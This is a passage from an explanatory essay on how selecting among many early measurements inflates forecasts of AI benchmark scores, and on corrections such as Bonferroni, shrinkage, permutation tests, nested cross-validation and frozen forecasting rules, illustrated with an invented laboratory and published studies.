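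DataDecide's results fit this account. Scores that compare the correct answer with the wrong ones behaved much like accuracy, and on five tasks the raw probability of the correct answer was a better predictor at small scale. Both papers used multiple-choice tests, but they covered different collections of models and addressed different research questions, so their agreement is stronger evidence than a high correlation from a single search.

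Knowing a mechanism reduces selection bias because it leaves fewer measurements to test. If the invented laboratory had read this work before looking at its data, it could have tested one measurement, the probability of the correct answer, instead of 20. With 12 recipes, the chance that a useless measurement passes the significance test would then be 5% rather than 64%. The estimate would still be too high if the laboratory reported it only when the measurement passed.

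This protection exists only if the reasoning comes before the results, because people can find a plausible reason why almost any measurement predicted well. Magnusson and colleagues found that the total probability of all the listed answers, right and wrong, was also a good early measurement. They suggest it may reflect how much a model has read about a subject. That could well be true, but they offered it after seeing the result, so it still needs testing. Even a correct mechanism may not be enough for a measurement to predict accuracy. The probability of the correct answer didn't help to predict accuracy on DataDecide's mathematics tests, where models write out an answer instead of choosing from a list.

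### How much did selection add?

Patel and colleagues come closest to measuring the inflation directly. The rank correlation of their best single measurement fell from 0.62 to 0.54 when they tested it on held-out benchmarks. They also searched all 82,160 combinations of three measurements, with many possible weights for each. The best combination had a correlation of 0.88 with all the data and 0.78 on held-out benchmarks. The larger search produced only a slightly larger drop, probably because so many of the combinations were nearly the same. In both cases, part of the drop may come from choosing with less data.

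If the invented laboratory's correlation fell from 0.62 to 0.54, its forecast for the thirteenth recipe would drop by only 1.6 points. The laboratory should expect a larger drop, because it has one benchmark and 12 recipes, while Patel and colleagues chose their measurement by averaging over 18 models and several benchmarks. Most of the models in their test had also helped to choose the measurement, which would tend to make the drop they found smaller.

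None of these seven studies measures how much selection inflates a threshold forecast. Most score rankings or average errors, which don't give the probability that a system will reach a fixed level. Krajewski and colleagues list the lack of calibrated prediction intervals as a limitation of their work. To measure the inflation, researchers would have to state probabilities using a selected measurement, compare them with later systems' scores, and do the same with a measurement not selected for its past success.

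## Can the inflation be corrected without new data?

Suppose the invented laboratory searches through 20 measurements and selects one with a correlation of 0.68, and the staff can't afford to train more large models. They can still analyse their 12 recipes in ways that account for the search. Some methods make it harder to choose a useless measurement, while others correct the estimate or its interval. The methods also differ in how much the staff need to know about the search.

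### Stricter tests

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance cutoff by the number of tests. With 20 candidates, the cutoff becomes 0.0025, which a measurement meets only if its correlation is at least 0.78. If all 20 measurements are useless, the chance that at least one passes falls from 64% to about 5%. The measurement the laboratory selected has a p-value of 0.015, so it fails the corrected test.

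The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is more lenient. It lists the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the kth p-value is at most 0.05 × k/20, and keeps the first k measurements. This limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of selected measurements that are useless. The procedure could keep the laboratory's winner only if at least five other measurements did nearly as well.

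Neither the Bonferroni correction nor false discovery rate control changes the estimates that pass the test. A measurement with a true correlation of 0.3 would pass the Bonferroni test about 1% of the time, and when it did, the measured correlation would average about 0.82. *Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters* (Yekutieli, 2008) shows a similar problem with the false discovery rate. In a simulation of 100,000 noisy effects, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure selected 932. Ordinary 95% intervals contained the true value for 95% of all the effects but only 65% of the selected ones.

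A companion method controls the false coverage rate, which *TwinPoSI* (2026) defines as the expected proportion of reported intervals that miss the true value. If a search selects R of m candidates, each interval uses an error rate of 0.05 × R/m. In Yekutieli's simulation, this made the intervals nearly 80% wider, and only 4.6% missed the true value. But the intervals were still centred on the inflated estimates. Yekutieli observes that they needed to move towards zero, with the least adjustment for the largest estimates.

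### Conditioning on the selection rule

Selective inference corrects the estimate by asking which results could have been reported at all. Take the simplest rule, in which the staff test one measurement and report it only if it is significant. The conditional likelihood of a possible true correlation is

L(ζ) = φ((z − ζ)/s) / P(pass | ζ)

Here z is the observed correlation and ζ is a possible true correlation, both on Fisher's scale, and s is the standard error, 0.333 for 12 units. The numerator is the usual likelihood. The denominator is the chance that a measurement passes the test if the true value is ζ. This chance is small when the true correlation is weak, so dividing by it makes weak correlations more plausible explanations of a significant result.

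The correction lowers the most likely true value to 0.34 for an observed correlation of 0.68. The 95% interval runs from −0.14 to 0.89, compared with 0.17 to 0.90 without the correction. The corrected estimate is close to the true 0.3 in our example, but it is very sensitive to the observed correlation. An observed 0.60 is corrected to 0.18, and an observed 0.75 to 0.65.

Geneticists use this kind of correction because their field had a severe version of the problem. Yekutieli cites a review of 301 studies covering 25 reported links between genes and diseases. For 24 of the links, the first positive report showed a larger effect than the other studies pooled.

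If a measurement was selected for having the highest correlation among 20 candidates, the correction must account for its having beaten the runner-up. When the candidates are independent, the runner-up's correlation replaces the significance cutoff in the calculation. A runner-up at 0.30 has little effect, leaving the winner's estimate at 0.65, while one at 0.66 lowers it to about 0.18. Each selection rule needs its own calculation, and none is possible when the measurement was chosen informally by looking at plots.

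### Intervals that cover any choice

Berk, Brown and colleagues (2013), in *Valid post-selection inference*, make the intervals wide enough to hold simultaneously for every coefficient in every model in a pool that the researchers declare in advance. This works without knowing the selection rule. The researchers can choose a model from the pool by algorithm or by eye, or change their minds halfway, and the intervals for their final choice will still all be correct at least 95% of the time.

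The corrected interval is wider than an ordinary one, which extends 1.96 standard errors either way. The new multiplier has to cover the largest error anywhere in the pool. For 20 independent measurements considered one at a time, it is about 3.0, which gives the laboratory an interval from −0.18 to 0.95. The pool grows quickly if the staff might combine measurements, since 20 of them can form more than a million different regressions. Berk and colleagues show that with p predictors the width can grow as slowly as √(log p) or as fast as √p, depending on how the predictors overlap.

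*Inference post region selection* (2025) points out that intervals narrower than these give too little protection when the selection procedure is unknown. Berk and colleagues show that a researcher who searches for the most significant coefficient needs the full interval width, and the laboratory's search was roughly of this kind.

Candidates that the staff drop without looking at the target scores don't count towards the pool. The staff could first discard near-duplicates and measurements that fluctuate a lot between checkpoints. If that left five independent candidates, the interval would narrow to between −0.03 and 0.93, but the estimate itself would still be an uncorrected 0.68.

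### Shrinking the estimate

A Bayesian correction starts from a prior, which is a distribution describing how strong such measurements usually are. Suppose their true correlations on Fisher's scale follow a normal distribution centred on zero with standard deviation τ. Van Zwet and Cator give the corrected estimate as

z* = z × τ² / (τ² + s²)

The fraction is the share of the spread in observed values that comes from real differences between measurements. A correlation of 0.68 is 0.829 on Fisher's scale, and s² is 0.111. If τ is 0.3, then τ² is 0.09 and the fraction is 0.448. Multiplying 0.829 by this fraction gives a z* of 0.371, which converts back to a correlation of 0.35, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.67. The table shows the results for other priors.

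| Standard deviation of the prior | Range containing about two thirds of true correlations | Corrected correlation | Predicted score for the thirteenth recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.10 to 0.10 | 0.07 | 51 |
| 0.2 | −0.20 to 0.20 | 0.22 | 54 |
| 0.3 | −0.29 to 0.29 | 0.35 | 57 |
| 0.5 | −0.46 to 0.46 | 0.52 | 60 |
| 1.0 | −0.76 to 0.76 | 0.63 | 63 |

With 12 recipes, the prior affects the corrected correlation about as much as the data do. With 50 recipes and a τ of 0.3, an observed correlation of 0.68 would shrink only to 0.59. The result also depends on where the prior is centred. If the measurement were the small model's score on the target benchmark, the staff might reasonably expect a correlation of about 0.5, and a prior centred there would also give 0.59, even with 12 recipes.

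The staff could use empirical Bayes, estimating τ from their own 20 candidates by subtracting s² from the variance of the observed values. But 20 candidates are too few to estimate it well. If the estimate of τ were 0.3, an error of one standard error in the variance could move the corrected correlation to anywhere between about 0.16 and 0.45.

If the prior is right, shrinkage removes the bias. Van Zwet and Cator prove that the bias of the shrunken estimate vanishes as the significance filter gets stricter. In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025) analysed 167 experiments that Meta had repeated. Ordinary shrinkage reduced the average error by 12%, and a version that shrinks each experiment by its own amount reduced it by 21%. Selection had done little harm in these experiments, since the uncorrected 90% intervals had 92% coverage.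 The laboratory has more to gain from shrinkage but knows much less about the right prior.

### Does a Bayesian need a second correction?

Some statisticians hold that shrinkage is all the correction a Bayesian needs. Yekutieli quotes Dawid's argument that a posterior distribution, which is the prior updated by the data, already takes full account of the data, so it is the same whether the researcher chose the quantity in advance or after seeing the results. In Senn's example, the estimated effect of the best-performing drug in a group doesn't depend on how many other drugs there were, provided the prior is known.

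Yekutieli describes a case in which selection does matter. Students' true abilities vary with a standard deviation of 1, their test scores add noise of the same size, and a college admits everyone who scores above zero. A professor at the college estimates the ability of a student who scored 1. Half of the variation in scores is noise, so the estimate is 0.5. A high-school teacher estimates the abilities of all students, but only from scores above zero, as if each student retook the test until they passed. The teacher's group includes a larger share of weak students than the professor's class, so the teacher's estimate for a score of 1 is only 0.10.

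Mudd and colleagues apply the distinction to product testing. A company that tests many different changes and launches the successful ones is like the professor and needs no second correction, but a company that tests a single change repeatedly and looks only at the successful experiments does need one.

The laboratory's search is like the professor's case because each of the 20 measurements has its own true correlation, so with a τ of 0.3 the estimate remains 0.35. A forecaster who reads about one popular measurement may instead be in the teacher's position, if many groups have tried it and only those with significant results have published. The same prior then gives an estimate of about 0.22.

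In practice, a bad prior probably does more damage than choosing the wrong side of this dispute. When Yekutieli used the correct prior in the simulation of 100,000 effects, the 95% intervals contained 95% of the selected values with no adjustment for selection. With a flat prior, which treats all values as equally likely, they contained 65%, the same as the ordinary intervals. *Bayesian Selective Inference* (2020) also warns that a very wide prior is appropriate only if the true effect is likely to be large.

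### Estimating how far luck lifts the winner

Another approach is to work out how good the best of K equally good candidates would look by luck. McLatchie and Vehtari (2023), in *Efficient estimation and correction of selection-induced bias with order statistics*, use the approximation

S = Φ⁻¹((K − 0.5)/K)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the corresponding point on a standard bell curve. S is 1.96 for 20 candidates and 2.50 for 80. They multiply it by the spread of the candidates' scores, which they estimate from the better half. If the best candidate's lead over a baseline is smaller than the result, they treat all the candidates as equivalent.

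The laboratory would select a strong correlation of either sign, so its 20 measurements count as 40 candidates and S is 2.24. Multiplying S by the standard error of 0.333 and converting back gives a correlation of 0.63, which is what the laboratory should expect from the best of 20 useless measurements. The selected measurement's correlation of 0.68 is only slightly higher.

McLatchie and Vehtari also correct the estimated performance of models built by adding one variable at a time. They subtract 1.5 times the expected lucky lead, though they acknowledge that 1.5 is a rule of thumb based on a single earlier example. In simulations with 100 variables, the correction worked well with 200 or 400 observations but removed too little bias with 100. The laboratory's situation is worse than the 100-observation case because it has fewer recipes than measurements. The method also assumes that the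 candidates are independent.

Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimate the lucky lead by resampling, which allows for correlated candidates. They study leaderboards, where the top model's score is probably too high because it was selected for ranking first. They draw 268 tasks at random with replacement from a 500-task benchmark, rank the models again, and record how far the new leader's score on the sample exceeds its score on the full benchmark. They average this difference over thousands of draws and multiply by √(268/500) to correct for the extra noise in smaller samples. They draw fewer than 500 tasks because the usual bootstrap, which draws 500, is unreliable when models are nearly tied.

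On SWE-bench Verified, the correction lowers the two tied leaders from 79.2% to 78.3%. To check the method, Xu and colleagues chose the leader and corrected its score using half of each benchmark's tasks, then scored it again on the other half. Across 14 benchmarks, the average error in the leader's score fell from 2.38 percentage points to 0.73, but results varied by benchmark. The corrected score was still 3.2 points too high on a LiveBench test with only 50 tasks, and 1.6 points too low on Tau2 Airline, which also has 50. The correction increased the error on two benchmarks where it was originally only about 0.2 points.

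They also ran a simulation with known true scores. The bootstrap reduced the leader's average bias from 1.41 points to 0.21, but the typical error in a single leaderboard fell only from 1.97 to 1.55, because ordinary noise remained. An empirical Bayes correction left 1.10 points of bias, probably because it estimated its prior from all 173 models, including very weak ones, which made the prior too wide to shrink the leaders' scores much.

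The laboratory could use this bootstrap to correct a leading model's benchmark score, which averages over hundreds of tasks. It would work poorly for the correlation across 12 recipes, because the same formula would draw nine recipes at a time, with repeats, leaving only six or seven different ones.

### Rerunning the search where there is nothing to find

The staff can also measure how strong a correlation their search would find by chance. They shuffle the 12 target scores among the recipes, which breaks any real relation with the small models. They then rerun the entire search, including every transformation and exclusion they would have considered, and record the best correlation. They repeat this a thousand times and count how often the best correlation is at least as strong as the one they found in the real data.

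About 26% of the shuffles will produce a correlation of at least 0.68 if the 20 measurements are independent, but only about 8% will if the measurements correlate with one another at 0.8. The staff don't need to estimate how strongly the measurements correlate with one another, because each shuffle reorders only the target scores and leaves the small models' results unchanged.

Shuffling is misleading if the units aren't interchangeable. With public models released over several years, it would remove the shared upward trend along with any real relation, and so understate how strong a relation can appear by chance. The forecaster should instead generate artificial scores that keep the trend but are otherwise unrelated to the early measurement.

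*Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning* (Nikolopoulos, 2026) does something similar for trading strategies, with an audit that runs a complete workflow, from data preparation to final trades, in five artificial markets. Four contain nothing to predict, though some keep realistic features such as calm and turbulent periods. The fifth adds a pattern in recorded prices that a sound strategy shouldn't be able to exploit. A workflow fails if it still finds significant profits on later data. If it passes, the audit runs it on real data and compares the winning strategy's result during the search with its result afterwards.

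In the simplest market, which is pure noise, the best of 10 strategies had an average test statistic of 1.90 during the search and 0.81 on later data. The best of 1,000 averaged 3.48 during the search and 0.80 on later data. A forecaster could compare the drop in real data with drops like these from pure noise.

The audit also shows why running the search is safer than counting candidates. Nikolopoulos tried 400 settings of a regularised regression on pure noise. The settings were so similar that a standard formula counted them as fewer than two independent candidates, yet the best one looked significant during the search 36% of the time, compared with 5% for a single test. For a more flexible learning method, the formula counted about three candidates, and the best setting looked significant 88% of the time.

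A search that passes such an audit may still have found nothing, and the audit can miss real signals. When Nikolopoulos added a strong signal that was often active, the audit detected it every time, but it detected an equally strong signal that was rarely active only 6.5% of the time, barely above the false-alarm rate. A shuffle test with 12 recipes has the same weakness. If the candidates are independent, a measurement needs an observed correlation of about 0.78 to pass, the same as under Bonferroni, so the test would nearly always reject a measurement with a true correlation of 0.3.

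### Avoiding the choice

The laboratory would have less to correct if it named one measurement before looking at the target scores and reported the result whatever it was. The estimate would then be right on average, and the ordinary interval would be valid but wide. An observed correlation of 0.3, for example, has an interval from −0.33 to 0.75. The staff might also name the wrong measurement. A search will usually find one strong measurement among 19 useless ones, while a random choice would find it only 5% of the time. Naming one in advance therefore makes most sense when the staff have good reason to expect that measurement to work.

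Another option is to use all the candidates. Suppose the staff put k measurements on the same scale, decide in advance which direction should count as good for each, and average them. If each has a true correlation of r with the target score and of c with every other measurement, the average has a true correlation of

r × √(k / (1 + (k − 1)c))

If 20 measurements each correlate 0.3 with the outcome and 0.5 with one another, their average correlates 0.41 with the outcome, which is better than any single measurement. But if only one measurement is informative and all 20 are independent, the average correlates only 0.07 with the outcome, compared with 0.3 for the informative measurement alone. The direction of each measurement must be fixed in advance, because choosing directions afterwards would make even useless measurements look predictive.

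Regularised regression is a compromise between these two approaches. It gives each measurement its own weight but penalises large weights, so a measurement dominates only if the evidence for it is strong. McLatchie and Vehtari recommend averaging or combining models, rather than picking one, when many have similar estimated performance. They also find that priors favouring small effects reduce selection bias, partly because the candidates then make more similar predictions. The staff still have to choose how heavy the penalty is, and if they try many penalties and report the best fit, they are selecting again, as with Nikolopoulos's 400 settings. With 12 recipes, it seems safer to fix a heavy penalty in advance.

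### When nobody knows what was tried

Most of these remedies need information about the candidates that weren't chosen. The Bonferroni correction needs the number of candidates, and simultaneous intervals need a list of everything the staff could have chosen. Selective inference needs the exact selection rule and often the runner-up's result. Shuffling needs the data for every candidate and a repeatable search. Nikolopoulos notes that standard corrections for searching assume a known number of candidates, which is often unavailable in modern machine learning.

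The missing number of candidates can change the conclusion. If the candidate measurements are useless and independent, the chance that any of them shows a correlation of at least 0.68 across 12 recipes is 7% with 5 candidates, 26% with 20 and 70% with 80. A report that mentions only the best candidate is consistent with any of these counts. Even an accurate count leaves out analyses that researchers might have run but didn't.

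Shrinkage is less vulnerable because its formula doesn't include the number of candidates. But the prior has to describe the kind of measurements searched, and a pool of mostly unlikely candidates needs a narrower prior than a few well-motivated choices. If the staff deleted the failures and estimated the prior from the remaining measurements, the prior would be too wide and would shrink the winner too little.

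A reader who can't find out which measurements were tried can still calculate how large a search would explain the result by chance. With 12 recipes, the chance that at least one useless measurement matches a correlation of 0.68 exceeds 5% once four are tried and reaches about one half with 46. Patel and colleagues list 80 measurements, so a search through 46 is plausible in scaling research.

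## What makes a held-out test fair?

Unlike most of those corrections, a held-out test doesn't require knowing what the staff tried. If the staff choose a measurement using some recipes and check it on others, the check is equally valid whether they searched 20 candidates or 20,000, provided the second set of recipes didn't influence the choice. That influence is harder to prevent than it sounds. The test models should also differ from the earlier ones in the same ways the forecasted system will, or the test will be easier than the actual forecast.

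### Repeating the choice in every fold

Cross-validation is the usual way to get a held-out test from a small sample. The staff set one recipe aside, fit a line to the other 11, use it to predict the target score of the one left out, and record the error. They do this for each recipe and combine the 12 errors.

Suppose all 20 of the laboratory's measurements are useless. The staff pick the one with the strongest correlation across all 12 recipes, typically 0.61, and then cross-validate it. Its typical error is about 9 points, compared with a little over 10 for predicting each score from the average of the other recipes, so the measurement seems to help. On new recipes its typical error would be about 12 points, because the slope of the fitted line is due to chance. In well over nine out of ten such searches, the chosen measurement would have a lower cross-validated error than the plain average.

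It goes wrong because every recipe helped to choose the measurement. When the staff set recipe 7 aside, they remove its score from the line, but they keep a measurement that won partly because it happened to match recipe 7. Statisticians call this leakage. Nested cross-validation prevents it by repeating the choice inside every fold, which is one division of the data into training and test cases:

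1. Set recipe 1 aside.
2. Correlate all 20 measurements with the target scores of the other 11 recipes and keep the best.
3. Fit a line using that measurement and predict recipe 1's target score.
4. Put recipe 1 back, set recipe 2 aside and start the search again.

With 20 useless measurements, the typical error is now between 12 and 13 points, so the staff can see that the search does harm. Any other choice that depends on the target scores, such as dropping an outlier or picking a curve, has to be made inside the loop too.

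The selected measurement can change from fold to fold, so nested cross-validation measures how well the search works rather than how well any one measurement predicts. With only twelve errors, it also estimates the typical error to within about a fifth of its size, which is too rough to tell a useless search from a slightly helpful one.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, used a nested design on a much larger problem. They collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, with 77% of the table empty, and compared 84 combinations of score transformations and prediction methods for filling the gaps. Within each fold, they tuned every combination on part of the training scores and measured its error on test scores not used for tuning. The method they adopted had a median error of 4.63 points.

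They adopted the method after seeing the test results, so a little test information leaked into the choice. This hardly matters, because the method also ranked first on the inner validation scores among methods that could fill every gap. Selection also adds little bias here because there are about 20,000 test predictions and the leading candidates are nearly equal, with test errors between 4.62 and 4.67 for the 15 most accurate configurations.

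In the same paper, Zeng and Papailiopoulos also searched for the five benchmarks that best predict a model's other scores, and reported a median error of 3.93 points. They chose the five on the same table they used to measure the error, so this is not a held-out result, as they warn readers. They also counted the five benchmarks' own scores as predictions with zero error. Those zeros, which could make up as much as 16% of the errors, pull the median down.

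### The cost of splitting 12 recipes

A simpler plan is to choose the best measurement using six recipes and test it on the other six. With only six recipes in the test, a correlation has to reach 0.81 to be significant. The staff could fairly use a one-sided test, since the first half fixed the direction, but they would still need 0.73. Even a correlation of 0.68 in the second half would have a 95% interval from −0.29 to 0.96.

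Splitting the recipes also makes the search less reliable. On six recipes, the best of 20 useless measurements typically reaches a correlation of 0.85. If one measurement has a true correlation of 0.7 and the other 19 have none, the staff would pick the right one about 65% of the time with 12 recipes, but only about 30% of the time with six. Once picked, the right measurement would pass the two-sided test on the other six recipes about a third of the time. The laboratory would therefore both find and confirm it in only about one attempt in ten.

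The staff also have to report the second-half result whatever it is. If they report it only when it is significant, they apply the significance filter again, now with only six units.

### How a held-out set wears out

Suppose the winner fails on the second half, so the staff test the runner-up. The held-out recipes are now part of the search. If the staff test ten independent useless measurements this way, there is a 40% chance that at least one passes. Smaller adjustments after a disappointing test, such as changing the curve or dropping an awkward recipe, cause the same kind of problem.

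A dataset can stop providing fresh tests after several teams have used it. Magnusson et al., Heineman et al. and Patel et al. all compared measurements on the DataDecide recipes. If someone picks the probability of the correct answer because it worked in those papers, then holds out five of the 25 recipes at random, the test isn't fresh, because those five recipes contributed to the published results.

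Held-out scores can also leak through a forecaster's memory. Zeng and Papailiopoulos had GPT-5.5, a language model, predict hidden scores from the results of five similar models. Its median error was 3.5 points when the prompt gave the real names of models and benchmarks, and 4.7 points when neutral labels replaced them. Knowing what a benchmark measures is a legitimate help, but the hidden scores were public, so GPT-5.5 may have remembered some of them. People who backtest a method on famous models may also remember the results.

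The surest way to renew a held-out set is to wait for new models, because nobody can tune a rule to scores that don't exist yet.

### Which models to hold out

A test with no leakage can still be too easy, because a random split usually leaves some training models closely related to the test models. Other splits reduce this similarity, and the right one depends on the forecast.

| Split | How the test models differ from the earlier ones | Forecast it resembles |
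|---|---|---|
| Random | Hardly at all | A missing score for a familiar kind of model |
| By family | Different data, design or developer | A model from a new developer |
| By scale | More compute or parameters | A larger version of an existing model |
| By date | Later release | The next model to come out |

The choice of split can reverse a conclusion. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compares 11 ways of estimating a model's score on a whole benchmark from its answers to only 50 questions. The simplest is to average its results on 50 random questions. The other methods also learn from earlier models that have answered every question.

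They tried two splits on 19 benchmarks. In the first, they assigned three quarters of the models at random to the earlier group and tested the methods on the rest. In the second, they used the weakest half as the earlier models and the strongest 30% as the test models. The table gives the average error in percentage points for four of the methods.

| Method | Random split | Stronger models held out |
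|---|---|---|
| Average of 50 random questions | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| 50 random questions plus regression | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Best of 10,000 random sets plus regression | 2.7 | 12.8 |
| AIPW | 3.3 | 4.0 |

The method that searched through 10,000 sets of questions did best under the random split, where its error was on average 42% lower than that of simple averaging. For stronger models, its error was 185% higher than that of simple averaging. The regression methods still did worse than simple averaging when each model was tested on more questions. With 200 questions, simple averaging was off by 2.0 points and the two regressions by 11.1.

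Augmented inverse propensity weighting (AIPW) was the exception. It starts from the model's actual average on the 50 questions and uses predictions from earlier models only to adjust for those questions being easier or harder than the rest. Bad predictions make the adjustment less useful but don't systematically pull the estimate towards the older models. AIPW beat simple averaging for stronger models on 18 of the 19 benchmarks, though only by 13% on average. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) reports the same pattern in its own extrapolation test, where random sampling did better than every structured method except AIPW.

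These methods had an advantage over threshold forecasting because the new model already existed and had answered 50 questions from the target benchmark. A laboratory with only a small model's results has less evidence for its forecast.

### Hidden scores and new releases

Zeng and Papailiopoulos seem much more optimistic, but their main test is closer to a random split. They hid half of each model's known scores and predicted them from the other half and from all the other models, including later ones. That is a fair test of filling gaps in a table, but a forecaster needs to know how well the method predicts scores for a model that isn't in the table yet.

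One held-out test covered 27 models released between early and late 2025. The predictions for each model used only data from models released before it, plus a few of its own scores. The test period was chosen before anyone looked at the errors. The median error was 9.2 points with one score revealed, 4.8 with five, and 2.6 with ten.

The improvement from five revealed scores to ten is partly an artefact, because the paper again counts revealed scores as predictions with zero error. With ten of Grok 3 Beta's 21 scores revealed, ten of the 21 errors are zero by definition, so the median error, which the paper gives as 0.5 points, is the smallest of the 11 real errors. This affects the 9.2 figure least, because only one score was revealed.

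The test splits the data by models' release dates, not by when their scores were measured. The table dates from May 2026, so an older model's row may include results measured after the new model came out. A strict backtest would also remove those results and any settings the researchers tuned using later models.

Splitting models by date usually makes for an easier test than splitting them by strength. The 27 new models included small, cheap ones such as GPT-4.1 nano, which were weaker than many models already in the table. In the harder test by Zhang and colleagues, every test model was stronger than every earlier model. The two papers also summarise errors differently, which matters because a few bad misses raise an average but can leave a median low.

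Predictions got worse when Zeng and Papailiopoulos removed the models whose scores most closely tracked the target model's, and also when the training models were older. Removing other models from the same company had no clear effect, so a split by company may be too lenient if another company has released a very similar model.

### A forecast for unfamiliar families

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tests one method on several kinds of unfamiliar model. The method uses a neural network trained on 144 DataDecide training runs. It takes a model's benchmark scores from the first 20% of a run, along with the probabilities the model gives to individual words in a sample text, and predicts the scores for the remaining 80%.

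The tests used runs with new random seeds, runs on a dataset absent from the network's training data, and models from two other families. The models from other families were five Pythia models, with up to 12 billion parameters, and OLMo-Hybrid-7B, which has a different internal design. The largest model in the training data had one billion parameters. Across all the tests and 66 tasks, the network's average error was 2.0 points, compared with 3.6 for the usual S-curve from loss to accuracy. When the team withheld 13 of the tasks from training, the network's error on them was no worse.

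The family split was useful because a test on new seeds alone would have made the S-curve look far more dependable. The S-curve's error was about four times as large on the new families as on new seeds, even though Hu and colleagues gave it the true future loss instead of a prediction.

Their comparison does favour the network in one way, because the S-curve wasn't given the first 20% of each test run. By their analysis, about 90% of the improvement came from replacing the S-curve with a network that uses those early scores. But early scores aren't enough by themselves, since a general-purpose network for extending learning curves had the same 20% and did only about as well as the S-curve.

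The network's 80% intervals contained 77.6% of the actual scores. That is close to the target, but the figure pools all the test runs, and coverage on unfamiliar families could be lower. The test included only two such families, and one of them, OLMo-Hybrid, comes from the same institute as DataDecide. The result is good evidence for forecasting the rest of a run that has already started, but weaker evidence for forecasting a large run before it begins.

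### Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves

Forecasts based on release dates need a split by time. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, fitted eight curves to each of four measures of AI progress. Two combine scores from many tests, one across subjects and one in mathematics. The third is the time horizon from the evaluation organisation METR, which is how long people take to do tasks that AI models complete half the time. The fourth comes from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems.

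Epoch AI used an expanding window to compare the curves, which ranged from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. It fitted each curve to the data up to some date, measured the curve's error on later models, then added one more observation and fitted the curve again. Because each fit used only earlier data, the curve's constants could not depend on the scores it was predicting.

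They calculated errors at five horizons but chose six months as the main one in advance, so they couldn't choose it based on the results. With four measures, four ways of preparing the data and two ways of averaging errors for some of them, each horizon had 24 comparisons. Across all five horizons, they would have had 120 rankings to pick from.

Epoch AI also checked how stable each ranking was by dropping single observations, or blocks of 10% for the daily data, and seeing whether another curve took the lead. Any curve that beat the leader in at least 5% of these trials joined the set of best performers. Epoch AI describes this as an approximate technique, not a formal test.

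Three of the four measures, all but WeirdML, showed strong evidence of acceleration. Across those three, the best curve was two straight lines, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for all other models. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast.

The test of this winning curve wasn't entirely fair. Epoch AI re-estimated the curve's slopes in each window, but the analysts already knew in 2026 that reasoning models had arrived in late 2024 and that progress had sped up around then. The windows for the general index begin in June 2024, when nobody would have known to draw a second line because there were no reasoning models to fit it to. Epoch AI doesn't explain how it handled those windows.

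We can still use the test to check whether two lines describe the period well once we know where the break is, but not whether a forecaster would have predicted the acceleration. One of the other curves, a straight line with a single bend, is a better test of that because a statistical rule had to locate the bend from the data in each window.

The evidence for acceleration is stronger than the evidence for any particular curve. Several other accelerating curves also predicted well on each measure, and most of them use no information about reasoning models. But the test windows overlap heavily. The period from June 2024 to April 2026 fits only three separate six-month windows, and the four measures cover many of the same models. Epoch AI could now fix both lines as they stood in April and score them on everything released since.

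### A rule frozen before the data existed

Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, ran that kind of test on a small scale. A rule is frozen if the forecaster records all its constants before the test data exist. Howe's rule predicts when a model will learn induction, the ability to continue a repeated sequence by finding its earlier occurrence and copying what came next. Earlier research had found that a simpler component, which attends to the previous token, forms first. The early measurement is the training step at which this component's score reaches 0.10.

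Howe trained 30 small models on an invented language with identical settings and different random seeds. The models learned induction between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The early measurement had a rank correlation of 0.977 with the time of learning and a median warning of 975 steps, about 15% of the run. A rule based on training loss had the same correlation but a median warning of only 50 steps, so it was mostly detecting the change as it happened. Anyone who selected measurements by correlation alone could easily have picked the loss-based rule.

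Howe used 15 of the runs to set an interval 300 steps wide, centred 975 steps after the alarm. The event fell within this interval in all 15 of the other runs. This was not a blind test, because all 30 runs already existed. The median over all 30 runs is also 975 steps, so the test runs may have influenced the interval's centre.

The next two tests were blind, because Howe fixed the rule and recorded it in a public repository before training the new models. The interval contained the event in 10 of 10 runs with a wider model and less repetition in the text, and in 9 of 10 runs with a new invented language. Howe had set the pass mark for the wider model at 7 of 10, which is lenient, since a rule that was right only half the time would pass about one time in six.

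Howe also measured false alarms by training models that couldn't learn induction, either because the text contained no repetition or because the model had too few layers. The rule gave no false alarms on these models. Howe then designed a language to trigger false alarms, in which attending to the previous token is useful in itself. The component formed and set off the alarm in all ten models trained on this language that couldn't learn induction. A stricter rule, which also required early signs of copying in the model's behaviour, gave no false alarms in those ten runs and a median warning of 1,900 steps in models that did learn induction.

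The 975-step gap was also fragile. Halving the learning rate or the batch size more than doubled it. Looking back over 80 runs, Howe noticed that the alarm came at a nearly constant fraction of the time to learning, about 84%. Howe then froze a new rule, that learning would occur between 1.11 and 1.36 times the alarm step, and it succeeded in all 5 runs at a new learning rate. But the new interval is much easier to hit because it is wider. For an alarm at step 5,500, it spans 1,375 steps, more than four times the width of the old one.

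In earlier experiments on grokking, where a model suddenly generalises long after it has memorised its training data, Howe found a probe that needed no labelled examples and seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning. The probe passed an initial validation and would have been reported as a success if testing had stopped there. It then failed a confirmation test with criteria fixed in advance. It raised false alarms on new runs and proved to be responding mainly to changes Howe had made to the training, not to approaching generalisation.

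### What 15 out of 15 establishes

A perfect record in a small test leaves room for a fairly high failure rate. If an interval's true coverage is c, the chance of n hits in a row is cⁿ. Setting that equal to 0.05 gives a 95% lower bound on coverage:

c = 0.05^(1/n)

For 10 hits out of 10, the one-sided 95% lower bound on coverage is 74%, because an interval with true coverage of 74% would still produce ten hits about one time in twenty.

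| Howe's test | Hits | 95% lower bound on coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Other half of the original 30 runs | 15 of 15 | 82% |
| Wider model, less repetition | 10 of 10 | 74% |
| New language | 9 of 10 | 61% |
| New learning rate, wider interval | 5 of 5 | 55% |

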